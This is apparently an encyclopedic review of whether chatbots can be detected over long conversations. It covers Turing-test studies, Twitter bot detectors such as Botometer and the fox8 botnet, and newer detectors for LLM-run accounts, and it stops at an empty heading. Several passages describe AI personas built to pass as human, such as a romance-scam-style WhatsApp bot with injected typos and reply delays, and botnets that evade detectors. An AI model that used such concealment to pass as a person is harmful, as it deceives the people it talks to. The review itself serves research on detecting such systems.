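# Whether conversational AI can still be detected over long interactions, and what gives it away

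## What it means to detect a machine in conversation

Detecting a machine in conversation means working out, from what a partner writes and when, that the partner is a program. Researchers have worked on the problem since 1950, mostly with conversations between strangers that last a few minutes. Chatbots can now keep up a conversation for days or weeks, and it isn't obvious whether the extra time makes them easier or harder to detect. They have more chances to make a revealing mistake, but the person also has more time to grow fond of them and stop checking.

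In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to get to know two strangers over WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Twenty-two finished. The researchers had not told them that one of the two strangers was a program, modelled on the playbooks of romance scammers. It had a job, hobbies and a family history, made small typing mistakes and went offline at night. Some volunteers briefly had doubts, usually because the partner seemed to know so much.

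Two different questions arise about that week. One is whether the program behaved differently from a human in some way that a suitable judge could have used. That is detectability, and it doesn't depend on anyone looking. The other is whether a volunteer actually concluded, correctly, that the partner was a machine. That is detection, and it needs a judge, who may be busy, charmed or simply not wondering. A machine can be detectable for years without anyone detecting it. So a study in which people fail to spot the machine has shown something about those people under those conditions, and there may still have been plenty to find. (The size of the difference does put a ceiling on every judge. Statisticians express it as total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that fixes the best accuracy any detector can reach.)

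### What the judge sees, and who the judge is

A judge may see a single message, a whole conversation, or an account's behaviour over time. A single message offers only its wording. A conversation also shows whether the replies fit together and how quickly they come. Following an account for weeks shows when it is active and whether it ever starts a conversation. Gressel and colleagues expected instant replies and a failure to start conversations to give a plain chatbot away immediately, and neither sign would be visible in the text of a single message.

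Judges differ too. The WhatsApp volunteers were unsuspecting partners who had no reason to run a test. An alerted interrogator knows that a machine may be present and can ask whatever seems most likely to expose it. A transcript reader sees the same words but can't ask questions and usually can't see how long the replies took. The last kind of judge is software, either a detector, which computes a score from statistical traces in the text or behaviour, or an LLM judge, a language model asked to read the transcript and give a verdict.

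The kind of judge can matter a great deal, even when the conversations are identical. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared different judges' verdicts on 500 transcripts of short tests, half with human witnesses and half with machines. The interrogators who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time, students who only read the transcripts 48.6%, and the language model GPT-4 36.4%. Chance would give 50%. The interrogators were recruited through social media and the students from a university's psychology courses, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. But the students did about as well as the interrogators at recognising humans and ELIZA, a crude chatbot from the 1960s, and did worse on the language models. This suggests that language models are harder to detect when the judge can't ask questions.

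How well the judge knows the person being imitated may also matter. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different kinds of judge, because a spouse knows how someone changes over time. This is still a conjecture.

### What counts as long

A conversation can be long in minutes, turns, calendar days or breadth of topics, and short in the others. Brunet separates calendar time, the number of exchanges, the amount of questioning the judge may do and the variety of contexts. He treats ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week as different tests. A span of many months shows whether anything ever happens to the machine, while a large number of exchanges gives it room to contradict itself.

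In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran games of up to five minutes, with a median of 8 messages, and then games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. The WhatsApp volunteers agreed to chat with each partner for at least an hour and three quarters, split into seven daily sessions. That is far longer than these laboratory tests but very short compared with a friendship. Brunet knew of no published study in which judges talked to a copy of a person for weeks or months to see when they would detect it.

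The effect of a conversation's length can also be misleading when the judge decides when to stop. Rathi and colleagues found that their student readers did worse on longer transcripts, and suggest that this was because the original interrogators could stop early. The interrogators probably did so when something had made them sure, so the short transcripts may have been the ones that contained a giveaway. Jones and Bergen removed the option to stop early for their 15-minute games.

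### The model, the persona and the software around them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Further training turns it into a chatbot that follows instructions and answers in turns. What it writes depends heavily on its prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. A persona prompt gives the model a human character and a manner of writing to maintain. Jones and Bergen's prompt described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For the purposes of detection, the same model with a different prompt is a different system.

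A prompt alone is still not enough for a week of texting. A model with only a prompt replies at once, in tidy blocks, and only when someone writes to it. It doesn't track the passage of time between messages, and it can process only a limited stretch of the past conversation. Gressel and colleagues built software to fill these gaps. Every morning, one component assembled a new prompt from the backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. When a message arrived, a second component determined whether to react with an emoji and had the model draft a reply. A further stage broke the draft into short bursts, loosened the punctuation, added typos and delayed sending it, sometimes for minutes. After a long silence, another language model assessed whether the volunteer had signed off for the day. If not, the program sent a light message to restart the conversation.

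A finding that people can or can't detect a given model applies to the model together with its prompt and the surrounding software. If the timing of its replies gives a machine away, for example, a programmer can fix that in an afternoon without changing the model.

### Turing tests, then and now

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the standard experiment in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must say which is which. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Turing's criterion was the comparison with the original game,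 but later writers have often treated the 70% prediction as a pass mark.

Early conversation programs got surprisingly far with simple methods. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock frame. From "It seems that you hate me" it could produce "What makes you think I hate you". He had it play a psychotherapist because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats, which left the user to supply the understanding. Judges tested similar programs in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest held from 1991 to 2019. Shieber (1994), a referee at the first contest, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that conversations lasted about seven minutes and covered a single topic, and that judges were forbidden to use "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges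 took the winning program for a human. Its declared topic was whimsical conversation, so its nonsensical replies passed as whimsy. Judges also mistook a real woman for a computer three times, at least once because the judge thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. Typing speed was already a known giveaway, and *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article on a later winner, mentions rules that controlled it so that programs could not be identified by typing too fast.

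Most current studies use one of two formats. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) is the best-known example with a modern model. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side and must pick the human. These interrogators know that exactly one is a machine, as Jones points out in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and they have a real person to compare it with. An interrogator in a two-party test has to compare the witness with an idea of how people write, and may call every witness in the experiment human.

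The test format can change the result. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) put the same models through a two-minute test with a single chat and a five-minute test with two chats side by side. They report that an off-the-shelf model could pass the short test but failed the longer one. The longer test also added a quiz to weed out inattentive participants and a bonus for correct answers, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra three minutes alone.

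### How to read the numbers

Suppose a detector reads ten conversations, five with machines and five with people, and scores each from 0 to 100 for signs of machine authorship. The machines get 95, 80, 70, 55 and 30. The people get 60, 40, 25, 20 and 10. If the detector labels everything above 50 a machine, it catches four of the five machines and wrongly labels one person.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: eight out of ten, or 80%.
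- The pass rate is the share of machines that the judge takes for human: one in five, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of humans whom the judge labels as machines: also one in five here.

If the cut-off moves to 65, the detector misses two machines and labels no humans as machines. Accuracy is still 80%, although the errors are completely different. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine scores higher than a randomly chosen human. The machine scores higher in 22 of the example's 25 machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank machines above humans no better than chance, and 1 means every machine scores higher than every human.

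False positives matter more outside the laboratory, where most partners are human. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations were with machines, then at the same rates and the original cut-off of 50, the detector would correctly flag 8 machines and wrongly flag 198 people, so only about 4% of those it flagged would be machines.

A pass rate also means different things in the two formats. In a three-party test, the only possible mistake is choosing the machine as the human, so the pass rate and the accuracy add up to 100%, and guessing would give 50%. In a two-party test, the pass rate has to be compared with how often interrogators judge real humans to be human. Rathi and colleagues cite a two-party study in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be 56.5%, which is poor but better than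 guessing.

A pass rate far above 50% in a three-party test shows that interrogators are responding to some difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If the witnesses behaved identically, interrogators would choose each about half the time, but in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games they chose one model over the real person 73% of the time. Brunet's measure of how well a judge discriminates accounts for this. It is |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 for a judge who is right half the time and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong. GPT-4, with 36.4% accuracy on the 500 transcripts, scores 0.27, and the live interrogators score 0.30. Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have given 63.6% accuracy, nearly as high as the live interrogators', but someone would have had to know in advance that GPT-4 was usually wrong. The reversed verdicts would also have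 called ELIZA human every time, because GPT-4 had always correctly identified it as a machine.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine can at best tie with humans, so if judges do worse than chance, the experiment was run badly. This is true of a machine that imitates human behaviour perfectly, but not of one that fits interrogators' expectations of a human better than actual humans do, which is how Jones and Bergen explain their result. They add that the difference between the model and the human witnesses may not be specific to machines. People vary in how human they seem to strangers, and the witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The interrogators got no feedback on their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have learned to interpret the difference correctly.

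## How automated Twitter accounts were detected, and what language models changed

Researchers were trying to detect social bots from months of behaviour long before chatbots could sustain a week of texting. A social bot is a social media account that looks like a person's but is run wholly or partly by software. Most of this work was on Twitter (now X), which for years let researchers download data from public accounts for free, while Facebook shared very little.

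*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first study aimed specifically at automated accounts on social networks to January 2010. The simple bots of those years had few followers and almost no personal information, and they posted the same messages repeatedly. Some researchers looked for them with rules of thumb based on signals such as how often an account posted or how similar its posts were, although these rules were contentious, according to a review by the Social Science Research Council. Most researchers moved on to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort accounts into bots and humans.

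One of the main early datasets came from honeypots, accounts that researchers set up to attract spammers. Sixty honeypots ran for seven months and yielded about 42,000 accounts, both bots and humans.

### The DARPA challenge

In February and March 2015, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a four-week contest to find bots that were trying to sway a debate (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016, *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge*). A company had recorded bots that competing teams ran on Twitter in late 2014 to counter anti-vaccine activists. It replayed the records in a simulated Twitter with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. Thirty-nine of the accounts were the bots, but the six contestants didn't know how many there were. They earned a point for each bot they found, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess and got a bonus for finishing early.

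Five of the six teams found all 39 bots. The University of Southern California did so with no wrong guesses. The winner, the company Sentimetrix, made one wrong guess but finished six days sooner. The sixth team found 38 and made 56 wrong guesses.

Clues that an account was automated came from every part of its record. A profile photo might come from a stock image library, or show a bearded older man on an account named MaryJones17. An account might post for a whole day without a ten-minute break, or leave suspiciously regular gaps between tweets. Some tweets had stilted grammar like ELIZA's. *AI-Powered Social Bots* (2017) adds that the bots' tweets tended to vary less in sentiment than the humans' tweets did.

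The three leading teams found that machine learning alone was not enough, because they had too few labelled examples. Sentimetrix identified four bots by hand, then found 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled them or were linked to them. It then trained a classifier, which found the last ten. Searching for similar and linked accounts worked because developers usually run many bots on the same code, with a few settings changed, and have them follow each other to raise their follower counts.

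These results are probably better than anyone could have achieved on the real platform, because the contestants knew the topic, knew there were bots to find and learned immediately whether each guess was right.

### How a feature classifier works

The Indiana University team in the contest also ran BotOrNot, a free public service it opened in May 2014 and later renamed Botometer. Its design, which Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) describe in *BotOrNot*, was typical of classifiers at the time.

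1. The program downloads an account's recent history: its profile, up to 200 of its tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it.
2. It converts this history into more than 1,000 numbers, the features. Profile features include the account's creation date and language. Timing features include the tweet rate and the gaps between tweets. Network features describe who retweets and mentions whom, and a related group covers the account's contacts, such as how many followers they typically have. Content features count parts of speech, and sentiment features measure, for example, how happy the words and emoticons are.
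3. For training, the developers supply the features of about 15,000 accounts with the label "bot" and 16,000 with the label "human". The program uses them to build a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the account posts more than a certain number of tweets a day, and ends in a label.
4. The score of a new account is the share of trees that label it a bot. If 70 trees out of 100 do so, the score is 0.7.
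5. The user chooses a threshold, usually 0.5, and counts every account above it as a bot.

BotOrNot reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the honeypot collection. Davis and colleagues warned that this score probably overestimated its performance at the time, because the examples were already several years old.

Almost nothing in this procedure depends on whether an account's replies make sense. A bot that answered every question with an irrelevant sentence could get the same score as one that answered well. This design suited the bots of the time, many of which only followed, retweeted or advertised. A fake follower, used to make a paying customer look popular, doesn't need to write anything. But the method is less useful to someone getting to know a stranger over WhatsApp, because a private chat has no follower network or retweets to examine. Little more than BotOrNot's timing, wording and sentiment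 signals would carry over.

### Bots that looked human one at a time

Bot developers adapted, and Cresci describes a second wave of bots, after about 2011, with fuller profiles and more followers. From about 2016, a third wave used stolen names and photos, had real followers and scattered a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues called these accounts social spambots in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017). The accounts in their dataset promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, advertised an app and spread links to products on Amazon.

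In an experiment that Cresci reports, hundreds of tech-savvy social media users recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones. Platforms removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

Researchers therefore began to compare accounts. One method writes each account's actions as a string of characters and searches for long sequences shared by many accounts. Humans behave too differently to share such sequences by accident, so a long one suggests that a single operator runs the whole group. By 2018, more of the new detectors analysed groups than individual accounts. The method can miss small or loosely coordinated groups, and it can flag humans who coordinate closely. It also requires access to many accounts at once, which a platform has but a person talking to one of the bots doesn't.

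Botometer continued to judge accounts individually. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a chapter by Botometer's developers, explains that human accounts tend to resemble each other, while different types of bot have different telltale features. For instance, frequent adjectives were a sign of traditional spambots, and an odd ratio of accounts followed to followers was a sign of fake followers. The fourth version of Botometer therefore had a separate random forest for each type of bot and one for humans, and took its score from whichever forest gave the strongest result. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites an AUROC of 0.99 for this version.

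New shared datasets also let researchers compare their detectors. TwiBot-20 was collected by crawling outwards from well-known users through the accounts around them, then labelled by hired workers. Its successor, TwiBot-22, was made for graph-based detectors, which learn from the network of connections between accounts. Detectors often scored above 90% on datasets of this kind, and sometimes almost 100%.

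### Whether the detectors worked

Botometer looked much less accurate when people inspected the accounts it had flagged. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018 Botometer scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61% of the bots in Botwiki, a public collection of automated accounts.

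Politicians and journalists may be unusual users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also obtained data from a published study of vaccine tweets that had counted almost 198,000 accounts as bots. They picked accounts from the list at regular intervals and inspected the 121 that still existed. Humans ran 116 of them, with no sign of automation. They included paediatricians, a public health officer in Kampala and people who had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog. The other five were harmless accounts, such as a feed of job openings.

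Bot scores also drifted over time. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the scores of 4,134 known bots and humans for three months, in English and German, and found the scores imprecise, especially outside English. For members of Congress, the false positive rate fell from 47% to 0.4% within about a year. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added those politicians to the training data. They repeated an earlier study of the followers of German political parties, which had classed 9.9% as bots during the 2017 election campaign. Twenty months later, the same threshold classed 51.8% as bots. They checked 109 of these supposed bots and found that none were bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score close to the maximum.

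Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they looked for bots by inspecting accounts, and Cresci's 24% detection rate suggests that people miss most sophisticated bots that way. But they could often establish the name and employer of the person behind an account flagged as a bot, so the false positives they found are hard to dispute.

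As in the earlier example with 1,000 conversations, most of the accounts a detector flags can be human if bots are rare, even with a much better detector. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It flags 180 of the 200 bots and 490 of the 9,800 humans, so only about 27% of the 670 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who counted flagged accounts would report that 6.7% of accounts were bots, more than three times the true share. If 15% of accounts were bots, about 76% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be bots.

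To correct for false positives, Botometer's developers supplied a second score from the third version on. It used Bayes' theorem to adjust for the share of bots among all accounts, which they set at 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil object that this is circular, because researchers who want to measure how common bots are must first assume an answer. They add that the 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose classifications nobody had checked by hand. That estimate may therefore have included many false positives itself. This is a strong objection to studies that use the scores to count bots, but it matters less if researchers only use them to decide which accounts to inspect.

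The way the shared datasets were collected and labelled may explain why detectors did so well on them and so badly in use. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) tried to match the best detectors with very small decision trees. On the dataset that contains the social spambots, they reached 98% accuracy just by checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published detector. The dataset's creators had started their crawl from well-known, verified users and had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

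A detector can therefore score highly by learning how researchers put a dataset together. Hays and colleagues also trained classifiers on nine datasets and tested them on a tenth, with each dataset taking a turn as the test set. In seven of the ten cases, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on bots and the accuracy on humans) was between 52% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The other three test sets shared data or collection methods with the training sets. These tests used only basic counts, such as the number of followers and tweets, and a richer classifier might have done somewhat better. But Botometer's developers found the same weakness in their own tests.

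The developers' reply is mostly about how to use the tool. Yang and colleagues accept that it is less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of accounts, and say that many users misread the original score as the probability that an account is a bot. They say the best approach is to label a sample of accounts from the setting being studied and train a classifier on it. Researchers who can't do this should, in their view, compare the distribution of scores in two groups of accounts, and try several thresholds if they need one. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, concede that bias and "hyped results" plague the field, but treat these as faults to correct. Gallwitz and Kreil would rather ignore every claim about the prevalence of bots that comes without a list of accounts. The two sides largely agree in practice, since neither thinks it is safe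 to rely only on a count of flagged accounts.

### The fox8 botnet

All these detectors date from a time when few bots could write a convincing reply. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to humans quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that did so and called the network fox8, after one of the sites, fox8.news.

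The Fox8 accounts had stolen selfies and profiles about cryptocurrency, and they posted a balanced mix of tweets, retweets and replies. The operator apparently used ChatGPT to write many of the posts without filtering out its refusals. About 81% of the 1,205 self-revealing tweets were refusals to write something harmful. Fox8 comes close to the credible example that Gallwitz and Kreil hadn't seen a year earlier, although it mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

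With a threshold at the middle of its scale, Botometer caught almost none of the accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and each account on its own behaved much like a human's. Although the profiles and text no longer gave the bots away, their coordination was still visible. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts in real communities are very uneven. The accounts also replied to each other far more often than those in a comparison group did.

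Yang and Menczer also tried two detectors that score text. GPTZero gave nearly all the tweets scores close to zero. A classifier from OpenAI did better when they averaged its scores over all of an account's tweets. It separated the fox8 accounts from 1,140 human ones with an F1 of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that the detector flags; 1 is perfect.)

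The same threshold, applied to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, labeled 815 of them (41%) as bots. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious on inspection. Many of the false positives had posted only one or two short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored over 60 out of 100. The earlier sample, with equal numbers of bots and humans, had made the method look far more useful than it was.

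### Detectors for accounts that language models run

Researchers have since built detectors specifically for these accounts. LLM-BotGuard (2025) combines features of an account's content with its network connections, and BotDMM (2026) tries to distinguish between humans, older bots and LLM-driven bots. TRACE-Bot (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further in combining text with behaviour.

TRACE-Bot uses data from an account's profile, its behaviour and its tweets. GPT-2, an early language model, converts the profile text into numbers. The program writes the account's history as a string of letters (O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply) and compresses it like a file. Repetitive strings shrink more, and automated accounts tend to be repetitive. Two text detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each tweet, and the program calculates the average,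 the maximum and similar statistics from those estimates. A small neural network then combines all these measurements and classifies the account as automated or human.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 consists of the fox8 accounts and the 1,140 human accounts that Yang and Menczer had matched with them. BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots from a simulated botnet and 1,000 genuine users. The table shows TRACE-Bot's accuracy with all the data and with parts of it removed.

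| Data available to TRACE-Bot | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and tweets | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour and tweets | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Some older designs also did well, including CACL, a graph-based detector from 2024, which reached 98.0% and 97.0%. Others did well only on fox8. BotMoE, from 2023, fell from 93.2% to 66.3%, and a 2019 method that also compresses behaviour fell from 82.0% to 53.0%. These detectors had presumably trained on accounts from the same datasets, which Botometer had not.

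The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other, which is odd for a detector whose main claimed advantage is combining text and behaviour. How the datasets were built may explain this. All the fox8 bots belong to one network, and Wang and colleagues divided the accounts at random, so TRACE-Bot was trained on some of an operator's bots and tested on the rest. The human accounts come from datasets collected years before ChatGPT. A detector could therefore score very well by learning what cryptocurrency profiles from 2023 look like, much as the word "earthquake" had worked as a cue before. A harder test would use a different operator's bots and human accounts from the same months.

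The lower rows of the table matter more for somebody in a long conversation, because a chat partner mostly sees messages and their timing. The results in those rows are clearly weaker, and TRACE-Bot's behaviour data covers only the order of tweets, retweets and replies. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2019 to 2024 and found similarly mixed results. Some controlled experiments reported detection accuracy above 98%, while others reported that up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots evaded detection.

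### The loss of free data

Outside researchers had always depended on what Twitter chose to share. In 2019, the company stopped supplying a location setting that had been important for detecting bots. In 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, it ended free access to its data. Until then, researchers with a single access key could check 43,200 accounts a day with Botometer, or 8.6 million with a simpler version. Yang and colleagues report that many research projects were cancelled or suspended because of the change.

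Yang and Menczer had found fox8 by searching months of public tweets for one phrase. They warned that repeating their analysis or finding new botnets of this kind might become impossible. This may be why TRACE-Bot's tests in 2026 still relied on a botnet from 2023 and a simulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure whether researchers would get what they needed. The platforms still have the full records, including data they never made public. They keep their detection methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how many LLM-run accounts they catch.

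## The case that a long conversation exposes the machine

Someone in a private chat has no follower network to inspect, but can keep asking questions, which the Twitter researchers couldn't do. Some researchers think this is enough to expose a machine eventually. In their view, a program can get through a five-minute chat by being friendly and casual and dodging the occasional hard question. In a long conversation, it also has to remember what it has said, keep its opinions and life story consistent, and still come across as the same person an hour later.

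Rahimov and colleagues argue that brief exchanges can't reveal weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning, and that AI "struggles to sustain the illusion of human-like intelligence over time". Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, also object to time limits because people under time pressure may fall back on simpler strategies, and a machine can use up the time with long answers, which leaves the interrogator fewer questions. *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025) sets the most demanding standard, "complete lifelong empirical indistinguishability". No experiment could apply that standard, so the evidence comes from much shorter conversations, the longest of which took 100 minutes.

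A long conversation could expose the machine because the judge gathers more evidence, or because the machine behaves less and less like a human over time. An experiment may show one of these effects without the other.

### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues ran three-party tests at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. After practising on a dummy chatbot, each interrogator sat in front of two laptops, one connected to the model and the other to a human in another room, and could continue for as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had specified in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

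Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified the machine. The researchers also ran 37 rounds of Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 interrogators were right. The men therefore fooled 21 interrogators, while the model fooled one. To meet Turing's criterion, the model would have had to fool interrogators about as often as the men did.

The games with the model lasted 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, while the games with a man and a woman averaged 24 minutes. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that language models may have passed in other studies because of the five-minute limit.

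Their own data can't confirm this. They tested whether a game's length predicted a correct verdict, across both kinds of game, and found no significant effect. This isn't strong evidence against an effect either, because the games with the model produced only one wrong verdict, leaving almost no variation in accuracy to predict. The interrogators also chose when to stop. If the easy cases ended early, this could hide a real benefit from extra time, and the interrogators in the four shortest games were all correct. A better test would assign different time limits at random.

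The persona may have been a bigger handicap than the lack of a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to pose as a student at the University of Canterbury, and interrogators from the same campus were well placed to check that story. The prompt also required formal language with frequent grammatical errors, in at most two sentences, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It included an instruction to wait before answering, to imitate typing, but a prompt can't control when replies arrive, so their timing may have helped the interrogators too.

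### A hundred turns that the model wrote itself

The longest conversations in this debate come from Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*. Few volunteers would chat with a program for 110 turns, so the researchers had the model write most of the conversation:

1. They gave the model 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told it to write like that person.
2. The model wrote a ten-turn conversation between that person and somebody else, supplying both sides. It did this for ten topics in a row, and the software added each finished conversation to the history that the model was imitating.
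3. A human then chatted with the model for ten more turns.
4. Judges read those last ten turns next to a conversation in which the real person had discussed the same topic with the same partner. They had to say which of the two involved a machine.

The judges were 236 volunteers. GPT-4's pass rate was 51.9% in 3-turn conversations, about what guessing would give. It fell to 38.9% at 10 turns and to 13.3% at 110 turns, 100 of which were self-written. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 51.8% to 32.1% and then 7.1% over the same lengths. Alibaba's Qwen-110B was down to 1.1% at 110 turns.

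The judges in the 110-turn test read only ten turns, the same number as in the 10-turn test. They had no more evidence, so the model's writing must have become less human. Wu and colleagues report that when each side could send only one message at a time, Qwen's messages went from an average of 4 words longer than the real person's to 14 words longer. Qwen also began to use emojis to summarise what it had just written. GPT-4 kept its style better but lost its initiative, and mostly agreed with whatever the other side had said.

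The procedure probably exaggerates this drift. By the end, the model had written about half the turns in the prompt itself, so it was partly imitating its own earlier output, with no real partner to correct its course. The software in the week-long WhatsApp study assembled a new prompt every morning, so drift had less chance to build up. Wu and colleagues showed that a model can drift a long way when it is fed its own writing, but their figures don't measure how quickly this would happen with a real person.

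The smaller fall, from 51.9% to 38.9%, is better evidence that judges benefit from a longer conversation. Those tests had no self-written turns, and the judges of the longer conversations just had more to read. However, the figures rest on only 25 pairs of conversations at each length, and the judges only read transcripts. An interrogator who could choose the questions might have learned more from the same ten turns.

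Some evidence for this comes from tests with language models as judges. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) reports tests in which one model imitated another and a judge tried to catch the imitation. When Google's Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's success as the judge rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. In the reverse case, Gemini's success rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five turns. The extra turns clearly helped these recent models, but the benefit came within a handful of turns, and telling two language models apart may be quite different from telling a model from a human.

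### Side-by-side comparison and incentives

The test by Rahimov and colleagues at first appears to compare a short test directly with a longer one. When the model had a persona prompt, participants correctly identified it in 18 of 41 two-minute chats (43.9%) and 22 of 31 five-minute tests (71.0%). Without a persona, they identified it in 28 of 41 (68.3%) and 27 of 29 (93.1%).

But the longer test also had a human for comparison, a quiz and a 50-cent bonus that doubled an interrogator's pay. The human witness earned the bonus too, so it may have worked partly by giving the witness a reason to try hard to seem human.

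The percentages aren't on the same scale either. In the two-minute test, every partner was a machine, although the participants didn't know this, so accuracy there is the share of people who answered "machine". Someone who could see no difference but tended to assume a partner was human would have scored well below 50%. In the side-by-side test, the same person would have scored about 50% by guessing. This difference alone could explain part of the rise from 43.9% to 71.0%.

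The extra three minutes also did little to test memory or a stable self, since the most common topic in the five-minute tests with a persona was the weather. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The Llama model tested in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) has 405 billion.

It is hard to tell from other studies how much side-by-side comparison helps. In earlier five-minute tests that Temtsin and colleagues summarise, interrogators recognised GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in only 24% of two-party games. They recognised it in most three-party games, but it had no persona prompt in those, which may account for much of the difference. Comparison should help, because an interrogator can put the same question to both witnesses. An experiment that tested the same model and prompt with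 and without a human witness would show how much it helps.

The effect of incentives is equally unclear. The interrogators in New Zealand got 36 out of 37 right without a bonus, so a bonus isn't essential. But they had come to a laboratory and practised beforehand. Rahimov and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, at a base rate of 50 cents, and some tried to get the payment without properly taking part. A bonus and a quiz probably matter more with participants like these.

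Restrepo Echavarría ran a smaller three-party experiment with ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp. The interrogator was right in nine of ten sessions, each lasting about seven minutes. Someone guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time, so this probably wasn't luck. But with only ten sessions, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Temtsin and colleagues complain that the report doesn't specify whether interrogators talked to the two witnesses at once or one after the other. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes the conclusion that the model fails the test.

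The interrogators explained afterwards that they had identified ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the human. An interrogator can notice that within minutes, without waiting for the machine to forget something or contradict itself.

### Newer models

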